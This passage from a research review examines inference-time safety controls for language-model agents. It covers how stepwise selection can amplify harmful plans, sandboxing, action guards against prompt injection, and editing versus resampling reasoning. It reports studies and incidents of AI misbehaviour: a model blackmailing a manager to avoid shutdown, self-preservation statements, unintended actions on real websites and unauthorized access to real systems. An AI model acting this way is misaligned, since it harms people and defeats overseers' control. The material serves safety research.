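A run of the robot lasts up to 200 control steps, so it can involve 40 choices, and their effects compound. Best-of-n on complete outputs makes no output more than n times as likely. If a system instead keeps the best of n continuations at each of T steps, each step can become up to n times as likely, and the whole path up to nᵀ times.

Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and the scorer wrongly favours all of them. The model produces this plan once in 100,000 runs. Sampling four complete plans and keeping the best returns it at most four times in 100,000. Sampling four candidates at every step and keeping the best selects each harmful step with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and completes the plan about once in 200 runs. That is nearly 500 times the base rate, and it uses the same amount of generated text as sampling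 four complete plans. With four candidates and five steps, selecting at every step can raise the base rate by a factor of at most 4⁵, or 1,024.

The same compounding makes stepwise methods efficient when the scorer is right. Rohatgi and colleagues attribute the computational advantage of step-by-step scoring to this difference between the change at one step and the change over a whole sequence.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) has some protection because, with enough particles, its weights cancel early scoring errors. With few particles, it corrects them only partly. A search that just keeps the top candidates does not correct early scoring errors at all.

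Applying a quantilizer at every step also compounds its effect on probability. Picking from the top tenth at each of five steps can make a path 100,000 times as likely as it would be without selection, while picking once from the top tenth of complete plans can make it at most ten times as likely. To keep the limit at ten over five steps, the system would have to pick from the top 63% at each step, which barely uses the scorer. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

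No one yet knows how much harm stepwise selection adds in practice. The 2026 theory of Wachi and colleagues covers only independent samples. It applies to an agent if the system draws whole trajectories independently and chooses among them at the end, but not to beam search, tree search or an agent that replans after each choice. They suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores amplifies a filter's errors more than choosing among independent samples does, but they have not proved or measured this.

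In mathematics, stepwise search can lose its advantage over repeated sampling as the number of samples grows. In one comparison in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a scorer of partial solutions began more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling, then lost its lead. In another, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The decline was worse on harder problems. The search may have promoted wrong solutions or discarded correct ones too early, and only the first would suggest a rise in harm. In Qiu and colleagues' jailbreak tests, harmful answers kept getting rarer as a token-by-token search widened. But that search ranked texts for safety alone, with no separate helpfulness reward that could favour the harmful ones.

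## How do these methods carry over to agents that act?

When an agent runs a command or submits a form, it changes something outside the model, so copying a particle takes more than copying its text. If two particles share a history in which the agent edited a file, each needs its own version of that file, or the next edit in one will change what the agent finds in the other. Discarding a particle removes its text but doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

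A safety filter for agents therefore has to choose among proposed actions before any of them takes effect. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Scoring the finished transcripts and keeping the best one would have come too late to prevent these actions.

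### Sandbox copies, live proposals and predicted results

A system can select among whole trajectories in a sandbox, among proposed actions in the real environment, or among predicted consequences.

A sandbox is a closed copy of the environment. Each particle gets its own sandbox, such as a virtual machine. When SMC copies a particle, it also copies the machine's state. If the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, the system can instead repeat the particle's actions from the start in a fresh machine. After the final selection, the system transfers the result to the real world, which can mean copying the finished files if the agent edited code, but requires repeating the actions live for a booking or a message.

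Repeating actions that passed in a sandbox is risky if the environment responds partly at random. Suppose that in the example of the agent without file access, the ending depends on how other software responds, not on the agent's later choices. Of the plans that ended safely in the sandbox, 8.7% began with a workaround, and a repeated workaround still ends in harm 80% of the time. Counting the plans without a workaround too, 16% of the repeated plans would be harmful. That is about half the rate without selection, and the risk remains because some plans passed in the sandbox by chance.

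The sandbox must also be isolated from real systems, because even the trajectories that the system later discards carry out their actions in it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test environment that was left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests as a result.

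An agent can propose several actions from the current state and have the system execute only the one a scorer picks, which requires no copies of the environment. But the system then follows a single trajectory, however many actions the agent proposes at each step. It therefore can't recover from an early scoring error by switching to a better particle, as SMC can if one is still running. The scorer also has to judge each action before seeing its result. For example, it must recognise from a command that a file will disappear, which is much harder than checking afterwards whether the file is still there.

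To try to supply that missing information, a system can use a simulator or a second model to predict what each candidate would lead to. The scorer then rates the prediction, as in the tests of the robot arm that chose among up to 75 action sequences. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) runs an SMC-style search entirely inside such predictions. For each particle, a language model proposes an action, predicts what the agent would observe next, and judges whether the step made progress. Particles that made progress get a higher weight in the next round of resampling. After several rounds, the system picks a remaining particle at random and executes only its first action. To save computation, this planner runs only when a separate check has repeatedly rejected the agent's ordinary proposals.

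With GPT-5, Xu and Fekri's full system completed 63.3% of tasks on a simulated shopping site, compared with 38.7% for a standard agent. They measured task success, not safety, and part of the gain comes from the check and a structured memory of the environment. Resampling also can't make up for a consequence that the predicting model misses. If the model doesn't predict that a command will delete a backup, none of the particles will include the deletion.

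### Agentic Monte Carlo

Hwang and colleagues select among whole trajectories in simulated environments. In their method, Agentic Monte Carlo (June 2026), a closed model such as GPT-5.1 chooses the actions, and a smaller open model estimates how well each trajectory will end. Let sₜ be the state after t steps and r(sₜ) the reward that the environment gives for it. The value function is

V(sₜ) = log of the average of exp((r(sₜ) + r(sₜ₊₁) + … + r(s_T)) / β)

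where the average covers all the ways in which the agent and the environment might continue. This is the logarithm of an optimal twist function, restricted to the rewards from step t onwards. The weight of a trajectory changes at each step according to

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ · exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/β)

The last term adds back the reward from the previous step, which V(sₜ) no longer includes. The formula contains no probabilities from the agent's model or the environment, because both run normally and together serve as the proposal.

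In one example from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, two trajectories began with the same search. After six steps, the agent in the first had found a product that met most of the requirements, and the value model scored that trajectory 0.6. The agent in the second had returned to the search page, and that trajectory scored 0.1. With β = 1 and no rewards so far, the first trajectory's weight is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times the second's. The first trajectory ended with the full reward of 1 and the second with 0.

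Hwang and colleagues trained the value model on the agent's attempts at a set of training tasks, teaching it to predict from each state the total reward that followed. They ran each task three times on WebShop and on SciWorld (simulated science experiments), and eight times on TextCraft (crafting items from recipes), and kept only the best attempt. This gave about 14,000 training examples for WebShop and 22,000 for SciWorld, but only 880 for TextCraft, which had 44 training tasks. For a closed agent, collecting these trajectories accounts for much of the cost. When a small open model produced them instead, scores with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent were lower, but still higher than best-of-15.

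The system resampled only at fixed steps, which Hwang and colleagues chose by testing different schedules. It resampled after step 6 of at most 10 on WebShop, after steps 4 and 12 of at most 20 on SciWorld, and after step 4 of at most 20 on TextCraft. Between these steps the values cancel out of the weights, so the value model doesn't need to run. With five trajectories, the fixed schedule scored 0.454 on WebShop, and resampling whenever the effective sample size fell below a threshold scored at most 0.435.

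The main experiments used 15 trajectories. The table gives the reward of the best trajectory, averaged over tasks and three trials. In the column for prompted values, the SMC system prompted an untrained model to estimate how well each trajectory would end.

| Environment and agent | One trajectory | Best-of-15 | SMC, prompted values | SMC, trained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.625 |
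| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.506 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.852 |
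| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

With trained values, SMC beat best-of-15 in eight of the nine rows. With prompted values, it was ahead in four, behind in four and equal in one, so most of SMC's advantage over best-of-15 came from training the values. But most of the improvement over a single trajectory came from having 15 attempts.

With GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, best-of-15 scored 0.889 and resampling scored 0.790. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's trajectories were too short and too similar to train the value model well, so resampling discarded some good ones. Resampling can lose good trajectories even when the values are exact. If one of two trajectories is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail, best-of-two always returns the successful one. Resampling with β = 1 gives the successful trajectory a weight of 2.72 and the failing one a weight of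 1, so 7% of the time both resampled trajectories are copies of the failing one. Hwang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, resampling with exact values never lowers the average reward of the set, but they note that it can lower the highest reward.

In scaling tests, 15 trajectories with SMC generally did about as well as 20 without it. SMC also made a cheaper model competitive. On SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini with SMC scored 0.673 at an average cost of $0.06, while GPT-5.1 with best-of-15 scored 0.533 at $0.18. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini with SMC cost less than half as much but scored slightly lower.

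Compared with retraining, SMC moves most of the cost from training to use. Hwang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for $395. The retrained model scored 0.182 on the test tasks, which cost $5 to run. The original model scored 0.216 using SMC with 20 trajectories, but it cost $148 to train the value model and $211 to run the tests. Running the tests a second time would have made SMC the more expensive option overall.

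### What a safety version would need

Agentic Monte Carlo optimised task reward, and none of these scores measures harm. An agent that unnecessarily read a private file and then bought the right product would get full marks. Turning the method into a safety control would take more than changing the reward.

The final selection needs a scorer for harm. In the experiments, both SMC and best-of-15 made this selection using the environment's own reward, which the benchmark supplies automatically. A developer would have to build a harm scorer that checks the state the agent leaves behind as well as the transcript. The target would also have to keep some task reward, since an agent that does nothing is usually harmless.

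The value model's training data would have to include bad runs, and keeping only the best of three attempts discards most of the bad ones. In the agent example, the value model would then estimate that plans beginning with a workaround end safely 79% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. For plans that begin by asking for permission, it would estimate 99% instead of 90%. The twist for asking would be only 1.3 times the twist for a workaround, instead of 4.5 times, so resampling would hardly favour asking.

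The system would also need to identify which actions it can't undo. Inside a closed sandbox, a late check wastes computation but does no damage. If a task requires sending a real email halfway through, the system has to pause all the particles before that step, choose one, send its email, and start the next stage from copies of the resulting state. All later particles then have the same ancestor, so each irreversible action causes the loss of variety that the remedies for particle collapse try to prevent. Reweighting the particles later can't correct a bad choice.

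### Blocking an action and asking for another

Systems that act on live environments often use a guard, a separate model that checks each proposed action before the system executes it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is rejection sampling with a cap of one draw, because the task ends without sampling another action.

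Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested a guard that lets the agent replace a blocked action. They built 45 computer tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the obvious way of carrying it out does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history the agent should keep. When the guard blocks an action, it returns a short written explanation, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state. The task ends after three blocked proposals.

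The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 62.2% of the tasks safely without a guard and did damage in the other 37.8%. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the guard, damage fell to 33.3%, safe completion stayed at 62.2%, and 4.4% of the tasks ended without a result. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The main limit was the guard's accuracy. It was right on 79.9% of a separate set of 324 labelled actions, but on only half of the 58 that came from these modified tasks. Allowing more than three proposals could have changed only the two runs that the guard ended, because in the 15 unsafe runs it had approved the actions that did the damage.

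Guards can do much better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on synthetic trajectories that share a beginning and then continue with either a safe or an unsafe action. On two sets of prompt injection attacks, the guard reduced the attacks' success rate by 77.3% relative to an unguarded agent, while performance on the user's tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. An injected instruction often leads to an action unrelated to the user's request. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's tasks, the damaging action also advances the request, so the guard has less evidence that the action is unsafe.

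Blocking an action with feedback differs from drawing again because the feedback changes the context. If the system redraws from an unchanged context, the new proposal comes from the same distribution as the old one, so an agent that proposes the damaging action 95% of the time will do so in all three of three draws 86% of the time. Feedback such as "this would also delete history from other sites" might make a safe proposal much more likely.

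The guarantees of rejection sampling no longer hold when the agent is told why its action was rejected. Three redraws can make any action at most three times as likely as it was, but an explanation can raise its probability by any factor. The approved actions also stop following the original target distribution, and the explanation affects later steps if it stays in the context. Revealing what the guard rejects could also lead the agent to a harmful action that the guard doesn't detect. With or without feedback, every retry gives an unreliable guard another chance to make a mistake. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did not test redrawing without feedback, so their results don't show which approach is safer.

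### Risk that builds up over many steps

A guard that looks at one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step is routine, but together they leak the file. Small risks also add up. If each of 50 actions has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, a guard that blocks only actions with a risk above 5% approves them all, even though the run has a 39% chance of causing harm.

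Lin and colleagues' guard keeps a numerical summary of the trajectory, which a small network updates at every step. Before the agent acts, the network predicts how the summary would change and derives two scores, one for immediate harm and one for approaching harm. The second score's training target is 1 at the last step before a harmful action, about 0.51 one step earlier, 0.26 two steps earlier and zero at all steps before that. The score therefore measures how close harm is, whereas an optimal twist would give the probability that harm occurs at any later step.

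False alarms also accumulate over a run. A guard that wrongly stops 2% of safe actions will interrupt 64% of safe 50-step runs. Lin and colleagues therefore set their threshold using the highest score that each safe trajectory reaches, which controls the share of safe runs with any false alarm.

On SafetyDrift, a set of trajectories in which risk builds up gradually, the guard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. All the detection and false-alarm rates reported for this test are multiples of 1/27, so the 3.7% is probably a single run. The guard was trained on other trajectories from the same collection, and it did worse on other datasets. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, the false-alarm rate rose to 29.4%. On ASSE-Security, which covers general security risks, the guard intervened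 before the first harmful action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

In a live test, GPT-5.1 worked on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases with simulated tools. Lin and colleagues' guard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 18.75% to 72.92%, while success on the harmless cases fell from 94.23% to 90.38%. TS-Guard, which mainly judges the current action, reached 66.67% with the same success on harmless cases. The two guards differed by only three unsafe cases, so this test gives little evidence that predicting ahead made the difference. Lin and colleagues' guard is fast, however, taking about 25 milliseconds per call, compared with 7 to 20 seconds for SafePred, which has a language model predict the consequences.

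The guard stops the agent without offering a replacement action. An SMC system could use the same warning to drop a particle and copy another, but Lin and colleagues did not try this. Stopping runs several steps before any harm also means stopping some that would have ended safely.

### Harm by omission

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something out. It may use a secret key for a legitimate purpose and then fail to delete it, leaving it where other people can read it. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such missing steps unfulfilled obligations. In one case, a coding agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login. It stopped once the tests passed, without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

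Feng and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each security failure in coding tasks where the agent's program worked. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.92% of the runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% contained a forbidden action, with some runs containing both. These figures depend on the labelling model's judgement and on tasks chosen to test security, so the balance may differ in other kinds of work.

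Drawing more candidates for each action doesn't prevent omissions, because there is no harmful action to reject. The last chance to catch an omission is when the agent tries to stop, and a guard must then use the whole history to work out what is missing. Feng and colleagues tested this on 240 real coding trajectories, half of which had unmet obligations. Three existing guard models found at most 5.60% of the missing steps. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97%, and a guard that Feng and colleagues trained for this task found 57.52%. Averaged over five general-purpose models, the share found fell from 42.82% when the earliest obligation arose within the last four actions to 25.48% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end.

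In a live test on 186 tasks, the trained guard listed the missing steps when the agent first tried to stop, and the agent could then continue. The share of tasks with a working and secure solution rose from 6.5% to 15.1%. Simply reminding the agent to check for security problems raised it to 8.1%. With the guard, 16 of the 39 programs that had worked but were insecure became secure, and three stopped working.

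Selecting among complete sandbox runs could also catch omissions, if the scorer checks the final state the agent leaves. But it can only return a secure solution if at least one run includes the required step. If every run had an independent 6.5% chance of being secure, whatever the task, 15 runs would produce at least one secure solution on about 63% of tasks. The rate would stay at 6.5% if the agent always succeeded on the same 12 tasks and never on the others. Feng and colleagues ran each task only once, so their results can't be used to tell these cases apart.

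## Does selected reasoning change behaviour more than edited reasoning?

An overseer can change an agent's reasoning before it acts, either by inserting a sentence from another source or by resampling. Resampling here means regenerating the text from a chosen point and keeping a version with the desired meaning. Macar and colleagues found that resampled sentences changed behaviour more than inserted ones, but other experiments found that inserted text had large effects, especially when it came early, stated a specific decision or left the model no room to reconsider.

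### Inserting a sentence or sampling one

Suppose a model is planning a threat and an overseer wants it to express doubt. The overseer could edit the reasoning by adding "But is this the right approach?" Alternatively, the overseer could have the model write several possible next sentences at the same point and keep one that expresses doubt.

Let c be the text up to the cut and M the set of sentences with the wanted meaning. After selection, the probability of harm is

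sum over x in M of p(x | c) · P(harm | c, x), divided by the sum over x in M of p(x | c).

After an editor adds the sentence e to the context c, the probability of harm is P(harm | c, e). Since the model's next words depend only on the text so far, selection can reduce harm more than editing only if the model's own sentences of doubt differ from the editor's.

Selection also works only if the model writes such a sentence. Suppose it expresses doubt 5% of the time at this point, and goes on to blackmail someone in 20% of continuations after doubt and 80% otherwise. Without intervention, the blackmail rate is 77%. A batch of 20 candidates includes at least one sentence of doubt 64% of the time. If the overseer lets the model continue as usual in the remaining cases, the rate falls to about 42%. Editing would lower it to 20% if an inserted sentence had the same effect as a selected one, because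 an editor can always insert the sentence.

### The blackmail experiment

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that Kyle, a manager, will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle is having an affair. Macar and colleagues ran four open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 new continuations from every sentence. At 50 sentences per chain, that makes 100,000 continuations per model, so they recommend the method for offline analysis, not live monitoring. A judge model sorted the final responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

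They then tried to deter the harmful behaviour with six kinds of sentence: alternative options, consequences, doubt, ethical considerations, a pause, and questions about the current approach. The edits used all three kinds of off-policy text: handwritten, from another model, and from the same model in another context. For resampling, they sampled a batch of candidate sentences at the same point in the reasoning and kept those whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were close to the intended meaning.

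The effects of the edits on blackmail and whistleblowing rates clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, reducing the behaviour by up to 100% for some targets.

The difference is much smaller in the text immediately around the new sentence. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before it with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

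| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
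| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan 67.4% of the time, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the edits. This gap is too small to explain the large difference in final behaviour. That difference may arise partly because a plan shift isn't necessarily an improvement. After one handwritten question, the model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and started thinking about how to use his affair against him. After one resampled sentence of doubt, it considered writing to the board about the business risks of the shutdown. Both count as plan shifts. The model may also change course for a sentence or two after an edit and then return to its old plan.

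### Ideas that come back

A reasoning model often repeats an important idea, so deleting one sentence may not remove it. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score, which is the number of rounds of regeneration the idea survives. In the first round, they regenerate the text from the target sentence onwards and find the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the idea has survived, and the next round starts where it reappeared.

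The basic measure of a sentence's effect on the outcome is the KL divergence between two distributions over the six types of response. One distribution comes from continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original, and the other from continuations that keep the original. By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only those continuations in which the original sentence's idea never returns.

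Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared most easily, after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email Kyle about his affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations, and that the decision to blackmail comes from recognising the leverage and planning to use it.

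Planning sentences score high on the second measure partly because of how it is constructed. A model that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to send a threat, so keeping only the continuations without such a plan also selects for harmless endings. The result for self-preservation is stronger evidence, because the outcome barely changed even when the idea never appeared. But this result covers only what the model writes. The model still reads about the shutdown in the emails, which could influence its choice even if it never writes about survival.

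A safety filter that reads reasoning should therefore look for plans more than for alarming motives, and it may need to redraw more than once. If a deleted plan returned in 80% of fresh continuations, the filter would need five draws on average to get a continuation without the plan.

### Why might a sampled sentence work better?

In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that an edit triggers error correction because the text is unlike what the model would write, so the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". The first explanation requires the model to detect in some way that the text isn't its own, which the next section examines, while the second requires only that the sentence fit badly with what came before. A generic "I'm not sure" isn't tied to any particular idea, whereas a sampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on the idea just before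 it.

One of Macar and colleagues' own tests favours relevance as the explanation. They gave an agent access to the model's token probabilities so it could choose likely wording for the inserted sentences. These sentences still changed behaviour less than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this to mean that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. But if likely sentences can also fail, unlikely wording isn't the whole problem, and a likely sentence can still be vague.

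The filter may also select for more than the intended meaning. A candidate such as "Threatening Kyle would be wrong, so I'll write to the board instead" would probably pass as an ethical consideration, but it also states a decision. If many of the selected sentences do this, the experiment compares reasoning that contains a decision to act differently with edited reasoning that only adds an ethical consideration. If the model generates such candidates mainly at points where its choice of action is still uncertain, a fair comparison has to make its edits at the same points.

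The main experiment was also biased towards resampling. Macar and colleagues intervened at the five most important positions in each chain, and they had measured importance by how much resampled replacements changed the outcome. To check for this bias, they repeated the test at random positions, and resampling again did better.

The local ranking reversed in mathematics, where handwritten sentences shifted the plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 55.1%. The model also ignored resampled sentences much more often (32.3% against 9.2%). This may be because a handwritten reminder to check a calculation is useful on almost any problem, while an objection to a blackmail plan has to fit the details of the plan.

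### Recovery from inserted text

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how well models recover from edits to their reasoning. They interrupted nine open-weight models between 10% and 90% of the way through chains of thought that had led to correct answers. Some edits were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. Others added noise (random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph) or misleading text (a wrong step, an invented fact or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic). Each model then continued from the edited reasoning eight times.

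In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly all problems. Recovery was better in larger models and worse after early edits. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, hold on", seem to help models recover from edits. They made up 15.3% of sentences in unedited reasoning, rose sharply after most edits, and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after an unrelated passage early in a logic problem, the share of problems on which models recovered rose by 20.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing removed much of the hedging, the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. An overseer who tidies up a model's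 reasoning could therefore make the model less likely to correct itself. Recovery also takes computation. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model.

A model's ability to recover from inserted text protects it against an attacker, but works against an overseer who inserts safe sentences into a harmful chain. If the model treats such a sentence as a mistake, it recovers by returning to the harmful plan. The evidence for this is indirect, because the tests used problems that every model had already solved, and the model could check a wrong step against the question. The blackmail scenario contains nothing that the model could use in the same way to see that a threat is the wrong answer.

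Models also fail to recover in some settings. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed misleading text at the start of the reasoning. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters could usually recognise an irrelevant passage when asked about it, but they often continued from it when it was inserted into their reasoning, and accuracy dropped. With short irrelevant passages, larger models did worse than smaller ones. Von Recum and colleagues point out that this test doesn't use the model's own reasoning. A model that starts from inserted text has no earlier work to return to.

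### When edits work

Editing the start of a model's reasoning can make the model safer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports tests that began the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Models based on DeepSeek R1 had refused fewer than 20% of harmful requests, and this sentence raised the rate by about 40 percentage points. In the two larger models, it reduced compliance with harmless requests by less than 2 points. The same kind of sentence worked less well in the middle or at the end of the reasoning. The models had little safety training, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

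An edit can also work if it states the intended outcome, even when no model would plausibly write it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without an edit, Albert Einstein appeared more than 99% of the time. They inserted a first-person thought about avoiding Einstein into the reasoning, with either a plausible reason or an absurd one, such as hatred of humans. Over 50 such questions, with the insertion, the expected answer appeared in 7% to 14% of lists from two Qwen3 models. DeepSeek-R1 included it in 44% of lists after a plausible reason and 26% after an absurd one. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models ignore text because it is unlike their own. But leaving a name off a list has no serious consequences. The inserted sentence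 also stated exactly what to do, whereas Macar and colleagues' sentences mostly raised a question.

Edits also change behaviour more if the model has to act at once. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid. Partway through its reasoning, they added a sentence asserting that its second choice of move was correct, then forced it to choose. It switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move in the unedited run a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. With more time to reason, the model might have switched back.

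Moving a longer passage of reasoning into a new prompt can change a model's answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence accounted for the change. One of the three kinds of edit that failed in the blackmail test also used text from a different context, but here the text was a coherent line of reasoning about the same question.

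### A robot that follows edited reasoning

The clearest case of an edit repairing behaviour comes from a simulated robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that takes a camera image and an instruction, writes a short chain of reasoning, and then produces ten movements. They changed the object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". In the last condition below, they kept the wrong instruction but replaced the reasoning with what the model writes when given the right one. Each condition covered ten tasks and 600 runs.

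| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction, and success rose on all ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the repaired runs would fall only 5 to 15 points short of normal, but the gap was 38.0 points. The wrong instruction was still in the context and may have kept influencing the movements. The second row shows that editable reasoning is also a risk, because anyone who can write to the chain can make the robot fail.

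This setup suits editing unusually well. The model produces its movements in a single pass straight after the reasoning, so it can't write "Wait" and reconsider, and Trinh and colleagues replaced the reasoning again before every set of ten movements. Selection would probably have worked poorly here, because a model that has just read an instruction about cream cheese may almost never write a plan for the stove, so no reasonable number of samples would include one.

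### How early does the decision form?

Selecting or editing reasoning can change a decision only before it is settled. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how early this happens in agents that had read a hidden malicious instruction. They restarted the agent many times from the same point and compared the outcomes. For Qwen3-8B, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed was already fixed when it read the instruction if it wrote no reasoning, compared with 62% if it did. In a set of banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that was still open, and the first 70% settled 62%. A late intervention can therefore still change some outcomes, but fewer than an early one.

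Part of a model's decision may also form outside its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues predicted from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Changing those activations reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. In such cases, a new sentence in the reasoning may have to overcome a preference the model already had, whether an editor wrote the sentence or the model sampled it.

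### Do the results apply to newer models?

None of these studies compares selected with edited sentences on a frontier model released in 2026. The four models in the blackmail experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and they behaved harmfully often enough in its scenarios for a reduction to be measurable. If a newer model rarely blackmails anyone in such a test, a reduction would be harder to measure. The newer model's harmful plans might also differ from those that Macar and colleagues removed.

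As models become more capable, edited reasoning could lose or gain influence relative to selected reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models were better at recovering from inserted text, so edits may become weaker while selected sentences keep their effect. But Yang and colleagues found that larger models were more easily misled by short irrelevant openings. Models also differ in how reasoning affects their safety. In Jia and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on made Qwen3 less likely to obey malicious instructions, but made Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to obey them.

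## Can a model notice editing, and can it evade selection?

Some models can tell that text in their context isn't their own, but they rarely say so unless asked. Selection inserts no foreign text for a model to recognise, though strong selection can leave statistical traces. Harmful text can also get through if the scorer gives it the wrong score, even if the model notices nothing.

### Asking the model

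In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they used only questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the other answer into the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its reply, or an earlier turn of the conversation. After the model continued, they told it that someone might have inserted text and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

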